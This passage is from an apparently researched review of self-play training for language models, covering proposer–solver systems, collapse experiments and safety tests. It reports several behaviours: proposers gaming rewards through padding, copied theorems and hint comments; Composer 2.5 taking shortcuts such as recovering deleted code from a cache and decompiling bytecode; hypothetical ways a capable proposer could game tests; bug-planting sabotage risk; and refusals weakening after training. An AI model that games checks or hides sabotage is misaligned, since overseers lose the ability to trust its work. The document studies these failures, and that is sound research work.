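| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Checkable | 44.1 | 44.9 | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Open-ended | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.2 | 17.3 |

J-Zero had an advantage in this comparison because its judge began as a Skywork reward model and neither rival had one. When the judge was frozen instead of trained, the 4B Qwen model still achieved about four-fifths of the full system's gain on checkable tasks and three-fifths of its gain on open-ended ones. The frozen version levelled off after about three iterations, while the full system kept improving through ten.

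The open-ended gains were large for the two Qwen base models and tiny for the instruction-tuned Llama, so J-Zero may mostly be teaching base models what instruction tuning would have taught them. Other language models also graded the answers on the open-ended benchmarks. Zhou's results show that convincing errors can fool several judges at once, so some of the improvement could be in persuasiveness, though that can't explain the gains in mathematics.

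Yang and colleagues warn that when the solver, proposer and judge all adapt to one another, they can appear to improve while independent measures stagnate or fall. J-Zero's mathematics scores suggest this didn't happen within ten iterations.

### Whose preferences the judge brings in

Language Self-Play and J-Zero are described as "data-free" and "zero data", but both use Skywork reward models, which depend on a great deal of human judgement. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained these models on 26 million pairs of replies from public datasets. Human annotators checked an initial set, using search engines and language models but making the final decisions themselves. Language models then labelled more pairs using the human decisions as examples, and reward models helped to filter the rest automatically. Self-play removes the human-written requests, but human preferences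 still affect every update through the reward model. Kuba and colleagues accept that the reward model's judgement limits how good their solver can become.

Human preferences are an outside standard, but they don't always reward correct answers. Zhou cites earlier research in which both people and preference models favoured convincing replies over correct ones. A model that grades itself has no outside standard. Language Self-Play's quality score comes from its own starting model, so if that model scores replies with headings and tidy lists higher, those replies could earn points whether or not users prefer them.

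The mix of requests also differs markedly between models, as Yu and colleagues found when they had several models write 1,000 requests each without examples. By one estimate, DeepSeek-V4's requests covered 12.0 distinct kinds and GPT-5.5's covered 11.1, compared with 20.0 for 175 seed instructions from an earlier project. Using those instructions as examples raised the estimate to as much as 29.1. The differences between models existed before any self-play, so a model that writes its own curriculum starts with the kinds of request it already tends to produce.

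None of the three self-play papers tested its trained solvers for values or for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The closest thing to a style measurement is a test of J-Zero's judge on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models. The judge's accuracy rose from 85.1% to 89.9% on pairs where the better reply was written more plainly than the worse one. The judge became less easily swayed by polish, but neither this result nor a refusal test would show whether the solver became more honest or more flattering. Researchers could test this by giving the solver questions that include a user's mistaken opinion, before and after self-play, and counting how often it agrees.

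## Agents that invent their own search and software tasks

Most tasks described so far call for a single reply. An agent works in steps, running a search or a command, seeing the result, and deciding what to do next. In three recent systems, agents set themselves tasks of this kind. The systems need no model as a judge, because the environment provides both the material for the tasks, most of which comes from people, and a way to check the result.

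### Dr. Zero: questions built from chains of searches

*Dr. Zero* (Yue, Upasani and colleagues at Meta and the University of Illinois, 2026) trained search agents without human-written questions. It started with two copies of an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, one as proposer and one as solver. Both could search English Wikipedia.

The proposer receives a passage and a number of "hops", or links in a chain of facts. For a three-hop question, it picks something named in the passage, searches for a second thing related to it, and then searches for a third related to the second. A passage about a film could lead to its director and then to the director's birthplace. The question would name only the film, and the answer would be the birthplace. The team fixed the mix of one-, two-, three- and four-hop questions at 4:3:2:1, so the model did not choose the length of the chains.

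The solver then makes five attempts. If k of them match the proposer's answer, the proposer earns

(5 − k)/4 if k is between 1 and 4, and 0 otherwise,

plus up to 0.5 for correct formatting. Like Absolute Zero's reward, this is highest when exactly one attempt succeeds.

Each attempt can involve several searches, so training takes a lot of compute. The usual method would have the proposer write four questions per passage and the solver try each one four times. Dr. Zero writes one question per passage and compares its reward with the rewards for other questions that have the same number of hops. This cut proposer training from 85 to 33 GPU-hours per round without lowering the average score.

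The main comparison was with Search-R1, a search agent trained on human-written questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly match the answer key, averaged over three one-hop and four multi-hop benchmarks. The untrained model received retrieved passages along with each question.

| Model | Training | One-hop | Multi-hop | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 42.6 | 15.2 | 27.0 |
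| 3B | Search-R1 | 40.8 | 26.6 | 32.7 |
| 3B | Dr. Zero | 46.7 | 22.0 | 32.6 |
| 7B | None | 44.2 | 20.0 | 30.4 |
| 7B | Search-R1 | 46.9 | 32.1 | 38.4 |
| 7B | Dr. Zero | 47.7 | 29.3 | 37.2 |

Dr. Zero nearly matched Search-R1 overall because it did better on one-hop questions. It did worse on multi-hop questions, which the chains of searches were meant to teach. Its large one-hop lead at 3B is partly due to Search-R1 scoring below the untrained model there. The 7B result comes from the second round of training, and a third round lowered it to 36.0.

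The proposer depends heavily on Wikipedia, although the paper's title includes the phrase "without Training Data". When the team removed the starting passage, the 3B model's average after one round fell from 30.4 to 24.5, the largest drop in any of their ablations.

The search engine doesn't check the proposer's answer, so an attempt counts as correct if it agrees with the proposer. Some of the published questions are flawed. One asks which formula uses the carbon equivalent to predict whether a weld will fail, and the recorded answer is "The carbon equivalent formula". Another asks which Melbourne footballer, besides Steven Febey, played in the Australian Football League's grand finals of both 1988 and 2000. The proposer wrote in its trace that the search results confirm Robert Harvey, who spent his career at a different club, St Kilda. A solver that found the right answer would get no reward.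 These errors look more like the mistakes of a small model than learned tricks, and a handful of examples can't show how common they are.

Yue and colleagues leave protection against reward hacking and bias to future work, and report no tests for unsafe or deceptive behaviour. Such tests would have been informative because the starting models were instruction-tuned and had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and further training could have weakened those refusals.

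### Self-play SWE-RL: breaking code and repairing it

Software tasks can be checked more reliably, because many projects come with tests. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had one model insert bugs into real projects and then repair them. The team, from Meta, the University of Illinois and Carnegie Mellon, used a 32B version of Meta's Code World Model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

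The proposer starts in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a project with everything needed to run it. Nobody tells it how to run the tests, so it has to work this out. It then submits a bug as five files:

- a patch that breaks the code
- a second patch that removes or weakens tests that would reveal the bug
- a script that runs the tests
- a list of the test files to restore before grading
- a program that converts the test output into a pass or fail for each test

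Suppose the project is an online shop, and the first patch deletes the discount code in one file and the tax code in another. Three tests now fail, and the second patch deletes them. The solver receives the broken code and the three deleted tests, and is asked to make the code pass them. It gets no written description of the bug.

The system checks each bug before the solver sees it. The tests must pass on the original code, enough of them must fail on the broken code, and the second patch must hide some of those failures. The system also restores the changed files one at a time. If restoring one doesn't make any failing test pass, the system rejects the whole proposal because that part of the bug has no visible effect.

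To block two easy ways to cheat, the system also deletes the project's version history, where the solver could look up the original code, and restores the original test files before grading, so editing the tests doesn't help. When a repair fails, the system can present the resulting code as a new task, containing both the first bug and the solver's mistakes.

The solver earns 1 if all tests pass and −1 otherwise. If s is the solve rate, the proposer earns

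−1 for an invalid bug, −0.8 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

For valid bugs, this reward is Absolute Zero's reward multiplied by 1.8, minus 0.8, so it favours the same difficulty, where the solver succeeds about a quarter of the time.

Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The standard error on the first benchmark is about two points, much smaller than the gain. The self-play model stayed ahead of a version trained on the same projects with human-written or human-curated issue descriptions and tests. Its skill also carried over to the benchmarks' ordinary-language problem descriptions, which the self-play tasks never included.

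As in Absolute Zero, rewarding the proposer for difficulty helped little. Rewarding every valid bug equally worked almost as well, perhaps because a single noisy score contains little information about what made a bug hard. Fresh bugs mattered more, since a model that only repaired bugs saved from earlier runs improved less.

Self-play used no issue descriptions or instructions for running the tests. But people still wrote the code and the tests used to check whether a repair is right. One of the proposer's prompts is to undo past changes, such as bug fixes, so some of the bugs it creates are old ones that programmers had already found.

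With a simple prompt, the proposer mostly made trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes worked better. The team saw no sign of the solver writing code that only satisfied the visible tests, but they recommend hiding some tests in future. When they tried to train for longer, the model ended up producing gibberish.

Wei and colleagues also describe theoretical ways a very capable proposer could score well without teaching the solver anything. If it controlled the tests, it could write one that passes at random a quarter of the time, which would give it the ideal solve rate whatever the solver did. If the tests were fixed, it could make the code fail at random and scramble the rest of the project so that nobody could find the cause. More simply, it could keep setting one kind of problem, such as multiplying ever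 longer numbers. They advise using varied real projects and stopping before the proposer drifts far from its instructions, so more self-play is not always better here, although it usually is in chess.

This training raises an unusually direct safety question because the model earns rewards for breaking code and hiding the damage. Its prompt tells it to leave no hints that the bug was deliberate. The paper's impact statement warns that people could misuse this ability to produce vulnerable code, but the team did not test whether the trained model sabotages ordinary work. The prompt does explain that the bugs will help train a bug-fixing system, so the model is following instructions, not deceiving the person who gave them. That context may or may not keep the model from sabotaging other work. Researchers could test this by asking the model for ordinary features before and after training and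 counting the hidden faults and weakened tests.

A later system, *SWE-growth* (2026), also trains a model to insert bugs, but adds a frozen teacher that attempts the same repairs as the student. If the teacher fixes a bug that the student couldn't, that shows the bug was fixable.

### Explorer-Zero: partial credit for long tasks

A single pass-or-fail result becomes less useful as tasks get longer. If a task takes 20 steps and the solver gets each one right 80% of the time, it will complete the task in only about 1% of attempts. In a group of 16 attempts, all would then fail about 85% of the time. When that happens, every advantage is zero, even if one attempt got through 19 steps and another failed at the first. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a group of 64 attempts would still have a 53% chance of failing entirely, and that it would take 299 attempts to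 reduce that chance below 5%.

The team, from ETH Zurich and Qualcomm AI Research, gave the solver credit for completing parts of a task. They used three simulated environments: ALFWorld, a household described in text; ScienceWorld, a house for simple science experiments; and AppWorld, a set of imitation apps with invented users. The proposer explores, announces a task and carries it out. Whenever it finishes a part, it can declare a subtask, and the system saves the state of the environment. The final state becomes the answer key. Doing the task first shows that it is possible, as with Alice in the 2017 experiments.

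The solver starts from the same initial state and receives only the task description. Its reward is 1 if its final state matches the proposer's, and otherwise the fraction of subtasks it completed. If four failed attempts complete 0, 1, 1 and 2 of three subtasks, their advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so the solver can still learn from them.

The system estimates the solve rate p from eight attempts, counting only those that complete the whole task, and the proposer earns

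1 − |2p − 1| + 0.3 × (subtasks) + 0.3 × (kinds of action)

where the kinds of action in AppWorld are the apps used. The difficulty part peaks when half the attempts succeed, as in R-Zero. The bonuses can outweigh it: a task that the solver never completes, with three subtasks and two apps, still earns 1.5.

The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed. The results for the first two environments are from a 4B model. Self-Challenging is an earlier method whose proposer also explores the environment but does not learn.

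| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld (30B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 7.0 | 25.2 |
| R-Zero, adapted | 24.3 | 24.8 | 47.3 |
| Self-Challenging | 66.4 | 35.7 | 51.9 |
| Explorer-Zero | 85.1 | 42.9 | 59.7 |
| Human-written tasks | 95.7 | 49.6 | 62.7 |
| Explorer-Zero, then human-written tasks | 98.6 | 63.3 | 69.2 |

Self-play did worse than training on human tasks in all three environments, though the gap was small in AppWorld. Combining the two worked best, but the combined version also trained for 200 more steps. Without subtasks, the AppWorld score was 45.8. Removing subtasks changes both the proposer's tasks and the solver's reward, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial credit.

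The subtask bonus encourages padding, and some appears in a published example where the proposer set the task of creating a Spotify playlist and adding four songs. The proposer declared logging in as a subtask, although its prompt forbids this, and the filter let it through. It also declared the playlist finished before adding any songs, so the saved state was an empty playlist. A solver that matched all three checkpoints could therefore earn the full reward without adding a song. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed attempt can earn as much as a successful one if it completes every subtask, but they don't report a solver exploiting this. Padding does not seem to have dominated, because a larger share of the proposer's actions contributed to the final task when subtasks earned a bonus.

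People built the simulators, filled the apps with data, and put some knowledge of the benchmarks into the prompts. In ScienceWorld, for instance, they wrote in the prompt that every task concerns one main object and specified how the task description should begin.

The team ran no tests for unsafe or deceptive behaviour, and they note in their ethics statement that the checks measure whether a task is complete, not whether it is safe or appropriate. In one example, the proposer empties a simulated user's Amazon cart and then writes a request to do so. It had been prompted to change the user's accounts, so this doesn't show a destructive tendency, but the final-state check would reward a harmful change in the same way as a harmless one. The method also needs an environment that can be reset, which rules out the live web.

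### Use by leading laboratories

These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters. It is unclear whether any leading laboratory trains its largest models on tasks the models set themselves. Press and industry accounts from 2026 contain no clear statement that one does, though a laboratory's technical report might.

The closest public account is *Introducing Composer 2.5*, published in May 2026 by Cursor, which makes a programming tool. It describes an agent that deletes features from real codebases so that the model in training can rebuild them, and the project's tests check the result. Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and was trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. Deleting features closely resembles the code removal in self-play SWE-RL. But Cursor doesn't specify whether the agent that deletes them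 is the same model as the one in training, or whether it is rewarded for setting good tasks, so this may not be self-play.

Composer 2.5 found shortcuts. In one task, it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools. Deleting code from a real project can leave traces of the answer elsewhere, and a capable solver may find them even if developers have removed the obvious ones, such as version history.

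OpenAI's methods are harder to assess because the company did not disclose GPT-5.6's training data or methods, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models*, a 2026 newsletter from DeepLearning.AI. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that one GPT-5.6 model had further trained a smaller one with little guidance. This shows that a model can run training, but not that it invented the practice tasks. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Axios in January 2026 that Google was exploring whether models could keep learning after their training ends. Such models would not necessarily invent their own tasks, because the tasks could come from users.

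Other accounts suggest that self-play was not yet standard practice. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, described companies gathering training tasks by hand or from user data. Amplify Partners, an investment firm, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying "there's no equivalent of self-play in LLMs". The robotics company Skild AI wrote in *Physical Self-Play* (September 2026) that self-play had lost momentum to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which it called simpler. Skild was promoting its own self-play method, and none of these outside accounts can rule out unpublished work at the leading laboratories.

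## Experiments on why self-play collapses

R-Zero's scores fell in its fourth iteration and Dr. Zero's in its third round. The model that Meta's team trained to plant bugs produced gibberish when it was trained for longer. Researchers usually respond to such failures by adjusting the reward. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) argue that the reward matters less than which tasks get into the training data.

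### Checking the tasks and checking the answers

The study separates two safeguards that Absolute Zero combines. The first is a gate that controls which proposed tasks enter the solver's practice pool. It admits a program only if the program runs without an error and gives the same output twice. When the gate is off, any response in a readable format gets in.

The second safeguard is grounding, which means basing the reward on true answers. A grounded solver earns 1 for matching the output that the interpreter recorded. An ungrounded solver makes 16 attempts, and each attempt earns the fraction of the 16 that gave the same answer. If 12 attempts give 34 and four give 50, each 34 earns 0.75 and each 50 earns 0.25, whichever answer is right.

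The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solve rate. The solve rate is the share of attempts that match the interpreter's output when the proposer is grounded, or the proposer's own claimed output when it is ungrounded.

Pu and colleagues used a 4B Qwen3 base model for both roles and had it predict the output of Python functions, as in Absolute Zero's deduction tasks. They then repeated the experiment in a tiny invented language with 15 operators, where every expression that runs gives exactly one whole number. They tested seven of the eight possible combinations. The table shows test accuracy after training.

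| Gate | Proposer | Solver | Python | Invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 71% | 61% |
| On | Grounded | Ungrounded | 67% | 63% |
| On | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Grounded | Ungrounded | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Ungrounded | Ungrounded | 0.7% | 18% |

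In Python, every version with the gate improved and every version without it collapsed. The starting score of 14% is low for this kind of test, so some of the improvement probably came from learning the answer format. That doesn't affect the contrast between the two groups.

The collapse happened in two ways. Ungrounded solvers learned to give answers that agreed with each other, whether or not they were correct. Within about 200 steps, their reward was close to the maximum while their true accuracy was close to zero. Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar failure in a model that gave the same answer to every problem. Grounded solvers failed because the pool filled with programs whose output can vary between runs. For example, a program might turn a set of words into a string, and Python can order the words differently on each run, so a solver that traces the program perfectly may still get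 no reward.

This explains why the two safeguards are unequal. The solver can't learn anything from a task with no definite answer, even if the check is accurate. When there is a definite answer, agreement can be a fair substitute for correctness, as it was in R-Zero's first iteration. Results from the invented language support this explanation, because its expressions can't be ambiguous and the grounded solvers stayed near their starting score there without a gate.

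The results in the invented language are less precise, because the test had only 150 questions. The scores of 60% with the gate and 58% without it differ by three questions, but the fall to 18% is far too large to be due to chance.

### Limits of the gate

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable, and that none of the rewards they tested is enough without one. Both conclusions need qualifying.

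Shafayat and colleagues found that rewarding agreement led to collapse on their hardest problem set, even though every problem in it had a definite answer. Valid tasks can therefore be too hard for agreement to reliably indicate correctness. The Python tasks may have been easy enough to prevent collapse within the 700 steps of the longest runs.

The paper's formula gives the proposer the full reward when the solver always fails, whereas Absolute Zero gives it nothing. Without a gate, this formula encourages the proposer to write unpredictable programs. Absolute Zero's rule might have discouraged at least those on which the solver always fails. An ungrounded proposer can even earn the full reward by stating a wrong output for its own program.

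Pu and colleagues also report that, without a gate, an ungrounded solver collapsed faster when its proposer was grounded. They call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox and suggest that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts agree more easily. But they also write that agreement is easiest to reach on ambiguous tasks, which suggests the opposite. In the invented language, the version with the grounded proposer ended with the higher score, 38% against 18%. The paradox needs testing in more runs before other researchers build on it.

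A further experiment let a fraction of the invalid programs through the gate, with both roles ungrounded.

| Invalid programs admitted | Accuracy on output prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

At 5%, accuracy barely changed, but the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on the training tasks had already grown from 0.16 to 0.44. At 40%, the model could no longer do the task it was training on, but its average over several kinds of test problem was still slightly above the starting value, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

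One result doesn't fit this pattern. When the team trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of invalid programs, accuracy at step 500 was 48%, compared with 69% when the gate stayed strict throughout. Yet admitting the same share from the start had done almost no harm. The discrepancy may be due to large variation between single runs.

### Valid problems that teach nothing

A gate can keep a run from collapsing, but the run may still stop being useful. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7B model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean never accepts a false proof, so the solver's reward was reliable. The goal was to prove as many theorems as possible from a fixed set of 3,323, and the proposer invented easier problems related to the unsolved ones.

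When the proposer's reward depended only on the solve rate, over 80% of its theorems eventually had an either/or conclusion, compared with under 10% of the target theorems. The conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the usual length. To prove "A or B or C", a solver needs to prove only one part, but it has to find the right one. Such theorems are an easy way to make a problem hard but solvable. They gave the solver more problems to train on but helped it less with the target theorems.

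The remedy was a guide, a frozen copy of the starting model that scores each problem for relevance and clarity. With the guide, the either/or theorems stayed rare, and the estimated long-run share of solved targets was 67.1%, compared with 65.5% without it. This 1.6-point difference is small, and Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. The team read problems generated in a long trial run, noted their flaws and wrote the guide's instructions to penalize them.

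Leaving the proposer untrained also avoided the strange theorems, but the solver soon learned to solve everything that proposer could write. A different failure occurred when one common training algorithm narrowed the solver's output until it was almost the same on every attempt. The solver then solved each problem either always or never, so the proposer received no reward and stopped learning. Chae and colleagues found that Absolute Zero's output also became less random during training, but more slowly when only the solver was trained.

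The proposer can also run out of new tasks. In the strict-gate runs of Pu and colleagues, late in training, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the pool, partly because most no longer suited the solver's level. The solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, improved more slowly on stored tasks until about step 440, and then stalled.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) treat this exhaustion as the main cause of decline in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. They ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measured how much harder the next round's text was for the small model to predict than the current round's. The difference reached zero in round 3, accuracy peaked in round 4, and a clear decline began in round 9. A fall to zero could therefore be a useful early warning. But random text is also hard to predict,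 so a proposer that drifted into nonsense would seem to be adding something new.

Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, use a measure that tries to separate noise from patterns a model can learn. In small runs modelled on Absolute Zero, the measure fluctuated while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems became repetitive. The researchers caution that the measure is new and that learnable patterns aren't always useful.

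### What Absolute Zero's developers tried and dropped

Zhao and colleagues describe several versions of Absolute Zero that they abandoned. They give few numbers, so the descriptions are more like case notes than experiments, but they show how a proposer responds to small changes in its instructions.

In one version, about half the prompts asked the proposer to build a new program out of one to three earlier ones. The team hoped programs would become harder as they accumulated. A filter rejected any program that didn't use all the earlier ones included in its prompt. The proposer often passed the filter by calling an earlier function and returning its result unchanged, so the new program was no harder than the old one.

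The reward did not penalise this, so a copy of g would earn as much as an original program of equal difficulty. Copying was also safe, because g had already passed every check, whereas the proposer would lose a point if a new program crashed. Liu and colleagues say that Absolute Zero's proposer tends to write these trivial functions, but Zhao and colleagues report them only for this version. They suggested running both programs and penalising the proposer when the outputs match.

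The final system picks the earlier programs shown in the proposer's prompt at random from the whole buffer. In another version, the team favoured recent programs and saw "potential collapse", which they don't describe further. The likely cause is a feedback loop. If the model happens to write several similar programs, these become its next examples, and it writes more like them. Random selection keeps older programs among the examples. Yu and colleagues describe the same risk for open-ended tasks, where a proposer that simply generates its most likely outputs comes to favour tidy, familiar tasks over rare and demanding ones.

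Adding outside variety did not clearly help. Starting the buffer with programming problems from LeetCode raised coding scores early on, but they levelled off at about the same point, and mathematics scores were lower. Extra rewards for unusual programs made no significant difference.

### Hints from the proposer to the solver

In the most puzzling of these cases, the team deleted the comments from the proposed programs to make the puzzles harder, then restored them when performance dropped. The comments seem to have given the solver hints.

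Absolute Zero's reward favours hints that usually don't work. The proposer gets the maximum reward for a comment that helps in one attempt out of eight, and nothing for one that gives the answer away every time.

These hints could be cooperation, leakage or gaming. They are cooperation if they help the solver learn to do something it can later do without them. They are leakage if the answer gets into the text by accident, as it might in any commented code, and the reward doesn't affect how often this happens. They are gaming if the proposer has learned to earn a reward by adding hints to puzzles the solver couldn't otherwise solve, while the solver learns only to read comments. None of these requires the model to intend anything, and one run could contain all three.

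The drop in performance fits cooperation best, but it could also happen without any hints. The stored programs serve as examples for the proposer. If they have no comments, the proposer may stop using comments to plan its own programs and therefore write worse programs.

The team also tried removing global variables, some of which gave away the answer. Scores dropped again, this time on the self-play tasks. The drop is hard to interpret, because removing leaked answers would lower those scores even if the solver had learned just as much. Zhao and colleagues left the variables in. They think the solver still reasons when it can see the answer and may benefit from doing so.

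Three measurements would help to tell the possibilities apart:

- Count the revealing comments and variables at different points in training, and do the same in a run where the proposer earns no reward. If the two counts stay similar, the reward isn't encouraging hints.
- Test the solver on new puzzles without comments. If practising with hints improves its results there, the hints taught it something.
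- Change some comments so that they suggest a wrong output. A solver that follows them is relying on the comments and not tracing the code.

Self-play can also include cooperation. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the proposer writes a question for a known answer, and the solver must be able to give that answer from retrieved documents. This check is meant to stop the proposer from winning with faulty questions. The two roles then compete as usual, with the solver trying to answer the question.

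### CompassPlay: rewarding tasks that point the right way

A model can learn very different things from two tasks with the same solve rate. *CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the difficulty reward with an estimate of how much a task would help on problems people care about.

The estimate uses gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, showing how a small change in that weight would affect the model's error. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction to reduce the error. If a proposed task and a set of reference problems have gradients that point the same way, a small training step on the task should also reduce the error on the reference problems. The reward measures the angle between them:

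cos(g, r) = (g · r) / (|g| |r|)

where g is the task's gradient, r is the reference gradient, g · r is their inner product, and |g| and |r| are their lengths. The result is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Suppose a model has only two weights and the reference gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. Four tasks with the same solve rate might compare as follows.

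| Task's gradient | Inner product | Cosine | Effect on the reference problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 | Helps |
| (12, 0) | 36 | 0.60 | Helps, but partly off course |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | No effect at first |
| (−3, −4) | −25 | −1 | Harms |

Absolute Zero would give all four tasks the same reward. The inner product would favour the second task because its gradient is long, while the cosine would favour the first. In a test with one run each, the cosine gave better final results. Tasks that the solver always or never solves still get no alignment reward.

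The coding version trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on Absolute Zero's puzzles. Its reference was 32 human-written competition problems, with solutions, from the MATH training set. The proposer never saw these problems, and the solver trained only on code. The table shows average scores on three coding and five mathematics benchmarks, with the standard deviation where there were three runs.

| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
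|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 40.5 |
| Proposer not rewarded | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Absolute Zero's reward | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 |
| CompassPlay | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 |

The coding gain is small but fairly consistent. The mathematics gain of 2.7 points is no larger than the variation between CompassPlay's runs. CompassPlay also uses more compute per step. With equal compute, about 69 GPU-hours, it led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. As in the original ablation, Absolute Zero's proposer reward added little, and in mathematics it did no better than giving the proposer no reward.

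*CompassPlay* calls mathematics "out-of-domain" because the solver never trained on it, but the reward used 32 outside problems to steer the proposer toward tasks that help with mathematics. People chose that direction and supplied the solutions. This is very little human data, though it affects the reward for every eligible task.

### Copied theorems in Lean

The Lean version used the same 3,323 target theorems as Bailey and colleagues. The proposer received a theorem that the solver had already proved, called the seed, and wrote a new one. The reference was the gradient of the seed's own proof, with no outside proofs used.

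The proposer soon learned to copy its seed theorems. A theorem about x restated as a theorem about y has almost the same proof, so its gradient points in almost the same direction as the original's. By iteration 75, 96% of the eligible theorems were close copies of their seeds. With a difficulty reward in the same setup, the figure was below 1%.

*CompassPlay* fixed this by multiplying the cosine by a novelty factor, 1 minus the fraction of words and symbols the two statements share, and copying fell below 0.5%. A near-copy with a cosine of 0.95 and an overlap of 0.9 now scores 0.095, while a new theorem with a cosine of 0.5 and an overlap of 0.4 scores 0.3.

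The corrected version took 93 iterations to prove as many targets as the difficulty reward did in 150, using 40% fewer GPU-hours. By iteration 150, however, it had proved only about 1% more targets (2,031 versus 2,010), and each method was run only once. Novelty alone did worse than the difficulty reward. Alignment alone did slightly better despite all the copying, so the copies were less harmful than they look.

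### Which behaviours the reward explains

The copied theorems are the clearest case of behaviour that follows directly from the reward. Copying earned a high score and became almost universal when only alignment counted, then nearly disappeared once it earned little. The either/or theorems followed the same pattern, spreading when only the solve rate counted and staying rare when the guide gave them low scores. Neither result requires assuming that the proposer was avoiding work or trying to defeat the solver.

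The reward's role in producing the functions that returned g(x) is less clear. The reward allowed them, and the penalty for crashes made them a safe choice, but an original program of the same difficulty would have received the same reward. The base model may already have tended to give the shortest answer that met the instructions. Comparing how often the model wrote such functions before and after training would show how much the reward contributed.

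A behaviour would need a further explanation if it lowered the proposer's reward, continued after a change stopped it from earning reward, or appeared in unrelated work. Examples would be a proposer that kept copying despite the novelty factor, or one that hid its hints from human readers when plain comments earned just as much. None of these studies reports such behaviour, but they measured tasks and scores and did not search the proposers' reasoning for signs of it.

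## Safety tests before and after self-play training

The Absolute Zero models are public, so anyone can compare their replies to harmful requests with those of their starting models. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) did this with four Qwen models in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. After self-play, every model gave fewer safe replies on every test. The team calls such unintended changes "misevolution". They did not test the Llama model that wrote about outsmarting humans.

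### Results for four models

The team used four sets of harmful requests and sent each request without any trick to get around a refusal. HarmBench has 400 requests, HEx-PHI has 300 and SALAD-Bench has about 21,300. For these three, another model judged whether each reply was safe. The team gave RedCode-Gen, which has 160 requests for malicious code, only to the coder models and counted refusals. The table shows percentages before and after self-play.

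| Starting model | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

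Safe rates fell by 2.7 to 11.6 points. The coder models went from refusing about a third of requests for malicious code to refusing almost none.

Shao and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero themselves for 200 steps on the two 7B models, measuring the HarmBench safe rate every ten steps. The smoothed curves trend clearly downward. These new runs make it less likely that the released 7B models were flukes.

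### Could the falls be due to chance?

Every HarmBench percentage in the table matches a whole number of replies out of 400. The general 7B model gave 256 safe replies before self-play and 238 after, a net loss of 18. A different set of 400 requests would have given a slightly different result. If p₁ and p₂ are the two safe rates, n is the number of requests and the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

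√[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

which is 3.4 points here. The 4.5-point fall is therefore about 1.3 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about one time in five. The next table gives each fall in standard errors.

| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3 | 0.7 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.3 | 3.0 | 18 |
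| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 2.1 | 2.8 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 1.7 | 2.5 | 13 |

Researchers usually look for a difference of about two standard errors, and only two of the four models reach that on HarmBench. The combined results are much stronger evidence of a decline in safety. The average HarmBench fall across the four models is 6.25 points, or about 3.7 standard errors, and all twelve safe rates fell. SALAD-Bench has so many requests that the choice of requests can't explain its results.

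The calculation is probably too cautious, because both versions of a model answered the same requests. The fall on the general 7B model would be 4.2 standard errors if 18 replies became unsafe and none became safe, but only 1.3 if 100 became unsafe and 82 became safe. Shao and colleagues don't report how many replies changed in each direction.

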